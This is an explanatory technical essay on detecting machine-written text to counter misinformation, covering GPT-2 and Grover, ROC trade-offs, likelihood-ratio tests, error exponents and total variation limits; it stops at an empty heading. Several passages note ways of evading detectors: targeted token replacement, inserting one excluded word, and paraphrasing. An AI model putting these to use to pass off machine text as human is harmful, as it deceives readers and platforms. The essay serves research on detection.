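# Detecting machine-written text as a defence against misinformation campaigns: hypothesis tests and their limits

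## Machine-written misinformation and the terms of detection

A detector of machine-written text is a program that judges whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and can use those patterns to produce new text. Schools and publishers now run detectors on essays and manuscripts, but researchers did much of the early work because they feared that misinformation campaigns would use language models to produce plausible text cheaply. These campaigns are organised efforts to spread false or misleading content, often through many sites or accounts.

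### GPT-2, Grover and the debate of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned), trained on 8 million web pages. Given the opening of a text, GPT-2 could continue it in the same style. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented samples that showed "coherence over a page or more of text", but only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Still, a program that can fill a page can produce a news article or a product review, and a campaign that uses one no longer has to pay a writer for each piece. OpenAI listed misleading news, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam among the possible abuses. Citing these concerns, it withheld the full model and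 released a much smaller one.

The decision divided researchers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists while refusing it to academics, and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous risk assessment. It also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it, because no vendor can fix fake text and powerful actors could build a similar model anyway. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that the public had never depended more on social media for facts.

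In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second model, Grover, built to study machine-written misinformation before it appeared at scale. Given a headline such as "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism", a publication and a date, Grover would write the article. Paid online workers rated articles for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 3. Human-written propaganda scored 2.19 on average, and Grover's versions of the same pieces scored 2.42. The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the ratings reflect style more than belief, and Grover's imitations of ordinary news rated below real news. But training Grover had cost about $25,000 in computing, which a serious propagandist could easily afford.

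Detection looked attractive partly because the alternatives were weak. Withholding a model could delay imitators but not stop them, and unaided readers were poor judges of machine text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which untrained people recognised machine text 54% of the time, and 72% of the time with a tool that highlighted unexpected words. Programs did better. Zellers and colleagues trained several classifiers on 5,000 Grover articles and tested them on equal numbers of human and machine articles. The best classifier built on another model was right 73% of the time, and one built on Grover itself was right 92% of the time.

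Zellers used that result to argue for releasing such models in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He reasoned that defenders needed a strong generator to build a strong detector, that anyone with money could train a larger generator, and that the existing models still required too much human labour to do serious damage. His team published the smaller versions of Grover and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied for it.

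OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. By then its researchers had a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. OpenAI judged this too low for a detector to work alone, and recommended combining it with human judgement and data about who posted a text and how. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its staff had mostly watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and other skilled groups are much harder to observe.

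### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, the units into which a program cuts a text. A token can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The program might cut "The senator resigned on Friday." into six tokens, counting the full stop.

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The senator resigned on", it might give "Friday" a probability of 1/8 and "marmalade" 1/20,000. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

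To write, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and in the example one run in eight would continue with "Friday". Developers often restrict the draw to exclude unlikely tokens such as "marmalade". Zellers and colleagues mainly used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, for instance 96%. The restriction makes the text more sensible but also easier to tell from human writing. Machine text produced this way always stays within the permitted range. If each token of a human text has a 96% chance of falling inside that range, a human text of 100 tokens has less than a 2% chance of staying inside it throughout.

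GPT-2 is a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict the next token. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to act as an assistant. Given the line "Write a news report about a flood in Leeds", a base model might continue with a second exercise, as though the line came from a school worksheet, whereas an instruction-tuned model would normally write the report. Some developers publish both versions, such as Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested a detector that compares the probabilities these two models assign to the same passage.

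Many detectors make use of perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token. For a text of *n* tokens with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, that is

perplexity = exp( −(log *q*₁ + … + log *q*ₙ) / *n* ).

Suppose the model gave "on" a probability of 1/2 and "Friday" 1/8. The pair has a probability of 1/16, and its perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely candidates. With "marmalade" in place of "Friday", the perplexity is 200. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because the program favours probable tokens. But as Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?*, people also write predictable prose, especially in technical fields or in a second language. Low perplexity is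 therefore evidence that a machine wrote a text, but it doesn't prove it.

### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

An accuracy of 92% or 95% doesn't show whose texts the detector gets wrong, which matters to anyone who has to act on the result. The usual terms for describing these errors come from hypothesis testing, the framework that *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020) uses. The default hypothesis is that a person wrote the text, and the alternative is that a machine did.

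A detector gives each text a score and flags it as machine text if the score is at or above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags. The score need not be a probability. Schnell notes that the figure in a display such as "98% AI-generated" may be an estimated share of machine-like sentences, or a raw model score rescaled to look like a percentage.

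This hypothetical example has 200 texts, 100 written by people and 100 by a machine, and two detectors that score each text from 0 to 100. Because there are 100 of each kind, the counts below are also percentages.

| Threshold | Detector A: human texts flagged | Detector A: machine texts flagged | Detector B: human texts flagged | Detector B: machine texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 30 | 88 |
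| 70 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 1 | 15 | 1 | 80 |

At a threshold of 50, detector A catches 95 of the 100 machine texts but wrongly flags 30 people. At 70, it catches 80 machine texts and wrongly flags 10 people. At 90, it wrongly flags only one person but catches just 15 machine texts. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires scores that better separate machine text from human text.

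The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all these trade-offs together by plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Detector A's curve passes through 15% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 80% at 10% and 95% at 30%. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The 200 texts form 10,000 pairs of one human and one machine text. If texts between neighbouring thresholds have equal scores, detector A scores the machine text higher in 8,385 pairs and ties in 1,250. Counting each tie as half gives 9,010 of 10,000, or an AUROC of 0.90.

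Detector B also has an AUROC of 0.90, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it catches 80 machine texts where detector A catches 15. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it averages over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, including rates that nobody would accept. The range from 0 to 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the AUROC. But that range may be the only usable one for a platform that screens mostly human posts, because even a 1% false-positive rate produces 10,000 false flags per million human posts.

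Real detectors show the same gap. In *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024) found a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught fewer than 20% of machine texts there at a 1% false-positive rate. They therefore favour the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate as the main measure, as do Perrone and Romano for the same reason. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) supplements the AUROC with a partial AUROC limited to false-positive rates up to 5%.

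Even a detector with an excellent ROC curve needs a suitable threshold, and the default may be a bad one. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) reports a classifier with an AUROC of 0.995 on a new collection of short texts. It caught only 48% of the machine texts at its default threshold because its scores had shifted on the unfamiliar material, although it still ranked the texts almost perfectly. The same threshold can also produce very different false-positive rates in different detectors. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces figures from RAID, a large test collection, in which one detector flagged 2.9% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and another flagged 99.3%. For a third, Fast-DetectGPT, the false-positive rate fell from 47.3% to 1.7% as the threshold rose from 0.25 to 0.95.

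Commercial detectors often return labels instead of scores, but their users still choose a threshold when they decide which labels to act on. GPTZero, for example, sorts texts into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human" and attaches a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives among essays that GPTZero labelled "AI". Counting "Mixed" as machine use and accepting lower confidence raised the false-positive rate about tenfold.

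### Machine-written, false, or part of a campaign

All these measures concern whether a machine wrote a text. A person worried about misinformation may instead want to know whether the text is false, or whether it belongs to a campaign. A text can have any combination of these three properties. A program can write an accurate weather report, a person can write a false rumour, and a campaign can circulate true stories that people wrote.

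Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested separately whether a detector could recognise machine-written text and whether it could recognise false text. They had Grover answer questions about CNN articles, checked which answers were true, and retrained Grover's detector for each task. It distinguished machine answers from human ones with 83% accuracy. It distinguished false machine answers from true ones with 71% accuracy, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label, partly because the false answers were longer. In another test, the team changed the meaning of *New York Times* articles by deleting one "not" or "no" and inserting another elsewhere. The detector could tell the altered articles from the originals only 53% of the time. People often write differently when they lie, but a language model's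 style stays much the same whether its statements are true or false. A checker therefore needs evidence from outside the text to judge truth, and in the CNN test a volunteer who could look things up did clearly better than one who could not.

Whether a text is part of a campaign depends on who spreads it and how. Solaiman and colleagues point to signs such as the number of accounts sharing an internet address, the connections between those accounts, and the time a user took to write a post. If a hundred linked accounts post the same accurate, human-written article within a minute, the evidence of coordination is in the accounts and the timing, which a detector that analyzes only the article cannot access.

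## Theory: the error rate of the best possible test

A person and a language model can write the same sentence, so no detector that analyses only the text can always be right. Varshney and colleagues worked out how well an ideal detector could do if it knew exactly how likely each source was to produce each text. They found that its error rate depends on the model's perplexity, which implies that better language models are harder to detect. This result is sound under idealised conditions, but their more general theory rests partly on conjectures, one of which is false as written.

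### The likelihood-ratio test

Let *P* and *Q* be the probability distributions of human and machine text, so that the human source produces a passage *x* with probability *P*(*x*) and the model produces it with probability *Q*(*x*). A test divides all possible passages into those it flags as machine-written and those it accepts as human. Its false-positive rate is the sum of *P*(*x*) over the flagged passages, and its miss probability is the sum of *Q*(*x*) over the accepted ones.

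In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that one kind of test is the best available at any given false-positive rate. It flags the passages with the highest likelihood ratio, *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*). A made-up language with only four passages shows why:

| Passage | Human probability *P* | Machine probability *Q* | Ratio *Q*/*P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| b | 4% | 40% | 10 |
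| c | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| d | 70% | 15% | 0.2 |

Suppose the tester can accept a false-positive rate of 5%. Flagging a and b reaches that limit and catches 60% of machine texts. For each percentage point it adds to the false-positive rate, flagging b catches ten percentage points of machine texts, while flagging c would catch only one. A real language has an astronomical number of passages, but the tester should still flag those that catch the most machine text for a given rate of false positives.

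*Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) applies this result to detectors and to the related problem of telling whether a text was in a model's training data. No working detector can run the likelihood-ratio test, because a tester with access to the model can calculate *Q*(*x*), but nobody knows the corresponding probability for human writing. The test is still useful as a benchmark, since no detector that judges the same text can beat it.

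### How fast the misses disappear

Longer texts contain more evidence. To find out how much this helps, suppose for now that each source draws its tokens independently, like balls from an urn. The key quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio per token over human text:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = average, over tokens from *P*, of log( *P*(token) / *Q*(token) ).

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Varshney and colleagues use a classical theorem, Stein's lemma, which gives the miss probability of the best test on a text of *n* tokens when the tester holds the false-positive rate at some fixed level:

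miss probability ≈ exp( −*n* · *D*(*P*‖*Q*) ).

The number that multiplies *n*, here *D*(*P*‖*Q*), is the error exponent. An exponent of 0.1 means that ten more tokens divide the miss probability by about 2.7.

In a long human text, the average of log(*P*/*Q*) per token is almost always close to *D*, by the law of large numbers. A test can therefore accept as human every text whose average is at least *D* − *δ*, for a small positive *δ*, and flag very few people. Each accepted text is at least exp(*n*(*D* − *δ*)) times as probable under *P* as under *Q*. The total probability of these texts under *P* is at most 1, so their total probability under *Q* is at most exp(−*n*(*D* − *δ*)). With longer texts, the tester can make *δ* as small as desired, which brings the exponent per token as close to *D* as desired. *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare,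 also gives the other half of the proof, that no test can achieve a larger exponent.

The exponent doesn't depend on the permitted false-positive rate. The miss rate declines at the same exponential rate whether the limit is 1% or 10%, although the stricter limit can cause many more misses in short texts. If the tester instead fixes the miss rate, the false-positive rate declines with exponent *D*(*Q*‖*P*), an average over machine text. The two exponents can differ greatly, and one of them is infinite for a common way of generating text.

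### The link to perplexity

A language model's cross-entropy on human text, *H*(*P*,*Q*), is the average surprise per token when people write and the model assigns the probabilities. Perplexity is its exponential. The entropy *H*(*P*) is the average surprise that would remain if the model knew the human probabilities exactly. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, the divergence is the gap between the two:

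*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = average of ( −log *Q* ) − average of ( −log *P* ) = *H*(*P*,*Q*) − *H*(*P*).

Training a language model to predict human text lowers *H*(*P*,*Q*) but can't affect *H*(*P*), which is a property of the language, so any reduction in *H*(*P*,*Q*) reduces the exponent by the same amount. According to Varshney and colleagues, researchers had previously used perplexity mainly because low values seemed to go with text that people judged to be good. The theorem gives perplexity a definite meaning as a measure of how hard the model's output is to detect.

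Suppose human text has a perplexity floor of 10, so that even a perfect predictor would be as uncertain about each token as about a choice among ten equally likely ones. A model with a perplexity of 12 then has an exponent of log(12/10), or about 0.182, and a model at 11 has one of log(11/10), or about 0.095. To reduce the miss probability to exp(−5), about 0.7%, the tester needs roughly 5/0.182 = 27 tokens for the weaker model and 5/0.095 = 52 for the stronger one. Halving the gap to the floor roughly doubles the necessary length, and a model at 10.1 would require about 500 tokens.

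The floor of 10 is an assumption, because nobody can measure *H*(*P*) without knowing *P*. A language model's cross-entropy gives only an upper limit. The difference between two models' exponents doesn't depend on the floor; for perplexities of 12 and 11 it is log(12/11), or 0.087. But the required text lengths do depend on it, and if the floor were 10.9, the same two models would need about 52 and 550 tokens. Perplexity scores can therefore be used to rank models by how hard they are to detect, but not to work out how long a text the detector needs.

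The formula is also asymptotic. It gives the rate at which misses decline in very long texts and ignores factors that change more slowly, which can outweigh the term it keeps in a text of 27 tokens. The figures of 27 and 52 tokens therefore illustrate how the length scales with perplexity, but are unsuitable as minimum lengths for a real detector. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove a limit that applies at every length. If tokens are independent, the false-positive rate and the miss rate of any test sum to at least half of exp(−*n*·*D*(*P*‖*Q*)). For the model with perplexity 11 and a text of 27 tokens, the sum is at least 3.8%.

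### When tokens depend on one another

The simple formula assumes that tokens are independent, which is not true of real text. It does not in general limit what a detector can achieve on real text, because word order can contain evidence that word frequencies lack. Varshney and colleagues argue that the limit still holds because the independence assumption "only makes the hypothesis test easier".

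In an imaginary language with two words, a human writer repeats the previous word with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1, so in the long run each word makes up half the text. A model has learned these frequencies but nothing about order, and it picks every word by flipping a fair coin. Comparing neighbouring words makes the difference obvious, because the model switches half the time and the human only a tenth of the time. A calculation that treats the tokens as independent leaves out this difference. It gives a divergence of zero, since the frequencies match, and wrongly predicts that no detector can do better than guessing. Taking order into account, the exponent is log 2 minus the entropy of a 90/10 choice, or 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 per token, so the miss probability reaches exp(−5) after about 14 tokens.

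Dependence between tokens can also make detection harder. If both sources wrote every word ten times in a row, ten tokens would provide only as much evidence as one. An exponent calculated as if tokens were independent can therefore be too high or too low.

Varshney and colleagues also give a better way to handle dependence between tokens. For a broad class of sources, the exponent is the limit of the average log-likelihood ratio per token as the human text gets longer. These sources are stationary, meaning that their statistics don't change with position, and ergodic, meaning that averages over one long text match the averages of the whole source. The formula *H*(*P*,*Q*) − *H*(*P*) still holds if both terms are rates that take the preceding tokens into account. A language model's perplexity already does this, because the model predicts each token from its context. The worked example with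 perplexities of 11 and 12 therefore doesn't need independent tokens, though it does need a stationary and ergodic source.

Human language fits this description poorly. One person's collected emails, however many there are, don't reproduce the statistics of English as a whole, because the person has particular interests and habits. The paper adopts the assumption while granting that it is "not quite correct". Treating "human text" as one distribution is dangerous in practice because a test with a low false-positive rate for the average writer can still flag one unusual writer repeatedly.

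### Markov models and two conjectures

So far, calculating the exponent requires the cross-entropy of a particular model. To describe models that nobody had built yet, Varshney and colleagues considered an idealised learner that is trained on *m* tokens of human text and predicts each new token from the *k* tokens before it, purely by counting. With *k* = 2, its probability for "Friday" after "resigned on" is the share of occurrences of "resigned on" in the training text that were followed by "Friday". Such a model is a *k*-order Markov approximation of the language.

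The paper starts from Csiszár and Talata's theorem that the learner's output approaches human text in Ornstein's distance as *m* grows. This distance is the average share of positions at which texts from the two sources differ when they are paired to agree at as many positions as possible. The theorem assumes that every token has at least some minimum probability in every context, and that the influence of distant words fades quickly enough. The order *k* may grow only in proportion to the logarithm of *m*.

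In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the minimum probability can't exceed 1/50,000, so the theorem's error bound shrinks only if *k* stays below half of log *m* / log 50,000. With a trillion training tokens, this limit is about 1.3, so the learner could look back only one token. Real language models can use contexts of thousands of tokens because they generalise between similar contexts instead of counting each one separately. They are formally Markov models because their contexts have a maximum length, but the theorem about counting doesn't describe how they learn.

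A second gap separates Ornstein's distance from the error exponent, which is a KL divergence. Known inequalities show that a small divergence implies a small distance. Varshney and colleagues needed the reverse, and conjectured that for whole texts of *m* tokens

*D*(*P*ₘ‖*Q*ₘ) ≤ *K* · (Ornstein's distance)²

for some constant *K*. Independent tokens are enough to refute this. Let *P* be a fair coin and *Q* a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The best pairing makes the two sequences differ at 10% of positions, whatever their length, so the squared distance is always 0.01. But the divergence adds up over tokens. It is 0.0204 for one toss, 2.04 for a hundred and 204 for ten thousand. The required *K* grows from about 2 to 204 and then to 20,400, and no constant is large enough for every length.

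Dividing the left side by *m* would solve this problem, and the theorem by Marton that the paper quotes for the opposite direction does include that division. Even with that change, the conjecture would fail for some pairs of sources, though its wording covers all of them. If *Q* never produces some word that *P* uses, the divergence is infinite while the distance is at most 1. The ordinary reverse inequality for single distributions avoids this because its constant depends on the smallest probability in *Q*. A corrected conjecture would need a similar condition.

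The paper inserts Csiszár and Talata's bound into its first conjecture to predict how quickly the exponent falls as training data grows. This second conjecture therefore has the same faults as the first. The link between a given model's cross-entropy and its error exponent doesn't rely on either conjecture, but the paper doesn't prove how quickly more training data would make detection harder.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* proves a result for Markov sources without these conjectures, by taking the sources as given without modelling how they were learned. It replaces the single human distribution with a class of writers and requires a low false-positive rate for every one of them. An editor may replace a share *ε* of the machine's tokens with any others, and the model then continues from the altered text.

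The theorem gives an exact boundary between detectable and undetectable text. Suppose a writer uses two words equally often, while the model uses the first 60% of the time. If an editor replaces one token in six, always with the second word, the model's share of the first word falls to 5/6 × 60% = 50%. The edited text then has the same distribution as the writer's, so no test can tell them apart, however long the text is. With less editing, the rates of both kinds of error fall exponentially towards zero as the text gets longer.

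In general, the boundary depends on the largest ratio of the model's probability to the writer's for any token in any context, taking the writer for whom this maximum is smallest. In a real language this ratio could easily be 100, and the editor would then have to replace 99% of the tokens to guarantee success. This is of limited use to the defender, because the context that produces the ratio might occur once in a million words, and the theorem guarantees only that the errors will eventually shrink, at a rate that could be extremely slow. The theorem also assumes that people and the model can use the same tokens in every context, which most text generators violate by design.

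### Why a published perplexity may not describe the output

Developers measure a model's perplexity from the probabilities it assigns to existing human text, often a standard collection such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-103. These are the model's full probabilities, which are above zero for every token. When the model generates text, the program usually removes unlikely tokens first, as in nucleus sampling. The output then follows a truncated version of *Q*, so the published perplexity doesn't apply to it.

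The cut also removes sensible words. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of a text that begins "My name". GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is", so a nucleus that stops at 95% contains only that word, and the program can never continue with "was". Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that removing tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that the program samples only tokens with some probability in the true language. Doing so necessarily discards other tokens that people use.

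If a person writes "My name was" and the truncated model has discarded "was", the model gives the text a probability of zero, so its surprise is infinite. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) notes that one such word makes the perplexity of the entire sample infinite. The cross-entropy *H*(*P*,*Q*) and *D*(*P*‖*Q*) are then infinite too.

An infinite exponent corresponds to a simple test. A tester who knows which tokens the program can use accepts a text as human if it contains any other token and flags it otherwise. This test catches every machine-written text and wrongly flags only human texts made up entirely of tokens the program can use.

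Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles through five open models and counted the tokens that common sampling rules would have excluded. The last column below uses their averages to estimate the text length at which only 1% of human texts would contain no excluded tokens, if exclusions occurred independently.

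| Tokens that the program may use | Human tokens excluded | Length for a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 most probable | 18.1% | 24 tokens |
| The 50 most probable | 8.1% | 55 tokens |
| Nucleus of 90% | 8.0% | 56 tokens |
| Nucleus of 95% | 3.9% | 116 tokens |

These lengths are probably too optimistic. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions can depend on one another, and a formulaic passage may contain hardly any. The test also requires knowing the exact model, its settings and the prompt. An editor can defeat it by inserting one forbidden word.

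Still, truncation changes the theory's main prediction. If a model had learned the human probabilities perfectly, its published perplexity would equal the human floor, and the formula would give an exponent of zero. But with 95% nucleus sampling, its output would lack the rarer words that people choose about once in 26 tokens, and their absence would be detectable in a long enough text. Better prediction alone doesn't remove this difference, because the sampling rule creates it. In the experiments, rules that discard only tokens below a very small fixed probability excluded fewer human choices, but even the best of these rules excluded 4–5%.

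A tester may not need to know the forbidden tokens. Garcés Arias and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on each text's average predictability and the variety of its word sequences. Across 1.8 million machine texts, the mean AUROC was about 0.97, with large differences between sampling settings. The human and machine texts came from the same prompts, and the team trained a separate classifier for each combination of model and setting. These conditions are more favourable than those a defender normally faces.

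Instruction tuning is another reason to distrust a published perplexity, because it changes the model's probabilities and a figure for the base model no longer applies. Even if the base model was an excellent predictor, tuning may give it recognisable habits that increase the divergence from human writing. The formula does not give the size of this effect, which must be measured on the tuned model.

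The prompt also changes *Q*. Varshney and colleagues reproduce a news report that the model CTRL wrote when given only a made-up CNN web address about a meeting between the US president and the British prime minister. For that report, the relevant *Q* is the distribution of text CTRL writes after this address, and it should be compared with the distribution of human news reports on such meetings. An average over Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to either distribution. A campaign can ask for the style of a local newspaper or an angry commenter, and each request produces a different pair of distributions with its own exponent.

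### Testing for a known generator

The ideal test needs *P*, which nobody has. A tester who suspects a particular model and can obtain its probabilities can instead check whether the text looks like that model's output, which doesn't require a description of human text. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a property of generated text that makes such a test possible.

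At every position in a text, the model's probabilities for the next token have an entropy, which is the expected surprise of a token drawn from them. The entropy is low after "My name", where one word has nearly all the probability, and high at the start of a sentence. The tester can calculate the average of these entropies over the whole text. The theorem is that if the model wrote the text, the text's log-perplexity (the average surprise of the tokens that occurred) converges to this average entropy as the text grows.

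The proof works because the model draws each token from the same probabilities that the tester uses. A token may be more or less surprising than expected, but the expected deviation is zero whatever came before. Deviations at different positions are therefore uncorrelated and tend to cancel. If no surprise can exceed some limit *L*, the variance of the average deviation is at most *L*²/*n*, which goes to zero as the number of tokens *n* grows. The proof does not require stationarity, ergodicity or a limit on how far back the model looks, so it applies to real language models far better than the Markov theory does.

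Mudireddy and colleagues propose a threshold based on the standard deviation *λ* of the average surprise, which the tester calculates from the same probabilities. The test attributes a text to the model if the text's log-perplexity is below the average entropy plus 3*λ*. By a standard inequality, at most one ninth of the model's texts should have a log-perplexity more than 3*λ* from the average entropy, so the test would miss at most 11% of them. This step is informal because it treats *λ* as fixed, although *λ* depends on the text. Radvand and colleagues later proved error bounds for dependent tokens, and these bounds fall exponentially with text length.

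The theorem's guarantee covers only misses. It doesn't establish that human text must fail the test, and Mudireddy and colleagues state that they haven't examined whether this is so. They do show that texts that pass make up a vanishing share of all grammatical texts. But people don't choose at random among grammatical texts, so this result doesn't limit the false-positive rate.

For example, a model of the two-word language might repeat the previous word 90% of the time. Its texts switch words at about one position in ten, and the test attributes any text with about that many switches to the model. This includes text by a person who switches at exactly every tenth word, even though the model would be very unlikely to produce such a regular pattern. A tester who knew how that person wrote could use the likelihood ratio to distinguish their text from the model's. To bound false positives,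 Radvand and colleagues have to assume a minimum gap between the surprisal of the other source's text under the model and the model's own entropy.

Experiments suggest that the gap usually exists. Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, always sampling from the 100 most probable tokens, and the log-perplexity stayed within 2*λ* of the average entropy in the examples they present. For a *Harper's Magazine* article, the log-perplexity under Llama was several *λ* above the average entropy. They had to put the author's word back among the candidates whenever it fell outside the top 100, because a single such word would otherwise have made the result infinite. They consider 1,000 tokens a relatively short text for this test, though most social media posts are much shorter.

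These were selected examples, with no measured error rates. Radvand and colleagues compared the same two quantities on 300-token passages, using three models and three kinds of writing, with 500 human texts of each kind. At a false-positive rate of at most 1%, their test caught between 72% and 100% of the machine texts. The lowest figure was for Qwen, a 32-billion-parameter model, continuing Wikipedia paragraphs. Both people and models have less freedom in choosing words when writing factual text. The test used the generator's exact probabilities in every case.

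Famous books cause a different error. Llama had memorised excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* so thoroughly that their log-perplexity fell several *λ* below the average entropy. The proposed rule has only an upper threshold, so it would wrongly attribute both excerpts to the model. A lower threshold, which Radvand and colleagues include in the general form of their test, removes this error.

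Knowing which model to test is the greater difficulty for a defender against misinformation. Mudireddy and colleagues also gave Llama a text written by OpenAI's o1 Pro. The text's log-perplexity, like the magazine article's, was well above Llama's average entropy. The test correctly rejected Llama as the author, but it couldn't show that the author was another machine.

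## Theory: whether better imitation makes detection impossible

The error exponent describes very long texts, but a platform often has to judge a single short post. Theorists then use the total variation distance (TV), which gives the exact error of the ideal test on whatever text is available. In 2023 one group of researchers used TV to argue that detection becomes unreliable as language models improve, while another used it to argue that detection is almost always possible. Their theorems are compatible because the first concerns one text and the second concerns many texts from the same source. Both treat human writing as a single distribution, and detection is harder without that assumption.

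### The smallest possible error on one text

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human text, *P*, and machine text, *Q*, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. In the earlier four-passage example, the set with the largest difference contains passages *a* and *b*. The machine produces one or the other 60% of the time and people do so 5% of the time, so TV is 0.55.

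Any test flags some set of texts, *A*. Its two error rates add up to

false-positive rate + miss rate = *P*(*A*) + 1 − *Q*(*A*) = 1 − (*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)).

The difference in brackets can't exceed TV, so the total error is at least 1 − TV. A test reaches this minimum by flagging every text that is more probable under *Q* than under *P*. Statisticians call this result Le Cam's lemma. In the example, 5% false positives and 40% misses add up to 45%, which is 1 − 0.55. If human and machine texts are equally common, the average error rate is half the total, or ½(1 − TV), as Schnell shows. A perfect detector would need a TV of 1, which means the machine could never produce a text that a person might write.

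The lemma also implies that the true-positive rate is at most the false-positive rate plus TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this to limit the AUROC. The highest ROC curve that the inequality permits starts at a true-positive rate equal to TV, rises one point for each point of false positives and stays at 100% once it gets there. The area under it gives

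AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.1, the AUROC limit is 0.595, not much better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55, and catching 90% of machine texts at a false-positive rate of 1% requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The ideal test doesn't always reach this limit. Le Cam's lemma guarantees only that its ROC curve touches the highest permitted curve at one point. In the four-passage language, the curves touch at a false-positive rate of 5%, and the ideal test's AUROC is 0.846, below the limit of 0.899. Straight lines from the point of contact to the two ends of the ROC curve give a lower limit of 1/2 + TV/2 for the ideal test's AUROC. At a TV of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is therefore between 0.55 and 0.595.

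### Whether better models have a smaller distance

To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues need both the AUROC bound and the assumption that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human text. They call this assumption intuitive but hard to analyse precisely, because nobody can estimate the TV between real text distributions from a limited number of samples.

They offer two experiments in support. In the first, they generated artificial sequences of three tokens from a known random source and trained small neural networks of different sizes to imitate it. The exact TV fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2 with human web text, after sorting the vocabulary into five groups and replacing each token with its group label. The estimated TV again fell with model size. But merging tokens hides most differences in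 word choice and can only reduce TV, so the result gives little information about TV over the full vocabulary.

The link between detection and perplexity gives a better argument for the assumption. Pinsker's inequality limits the TV between two sources of *n*-token texts to √(*nD*/2), where *D* is the KL divergence per token. For a model with a perplexity of 10.1 and a hypothetical human floor of 10, the limit is 0.22 for 10 tokens and 0.71 for 100. Better prediction therefore lowers the limit on TV for texts of any fixed length.

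This limit doesn't apply if the program discards unlikely tokens before sampling, because the divergence can then be infinite. For 95% nucleus sampling, the earlier estimate was that 116 tokens are enough for a 1% false-positive rate. That implies a TV of at least 0.99 at that length, however good the model's predictions are.

A detector's results also give a lower limit on TV, because its true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate can't exceed TV. Even the lowest detection rate that Radvand and colleagues found, 72%, implies a TV of at least about 0.71 for their 300-token passages. The figure of 0.1 illustrates the theorem but isn't an estimate for texts of that length.

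Sadasivan and colleagues also point out that the bound applies to any two distributions. *P* could be the writing of one person or group, and *Q* the output of a model trained to imitate it. Someone who wants to evade detection can try to reduce the distance between *P* and *Q* directly, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that automatic paraphrasing weakened several kinds of detector.

### Pooling texts from one source

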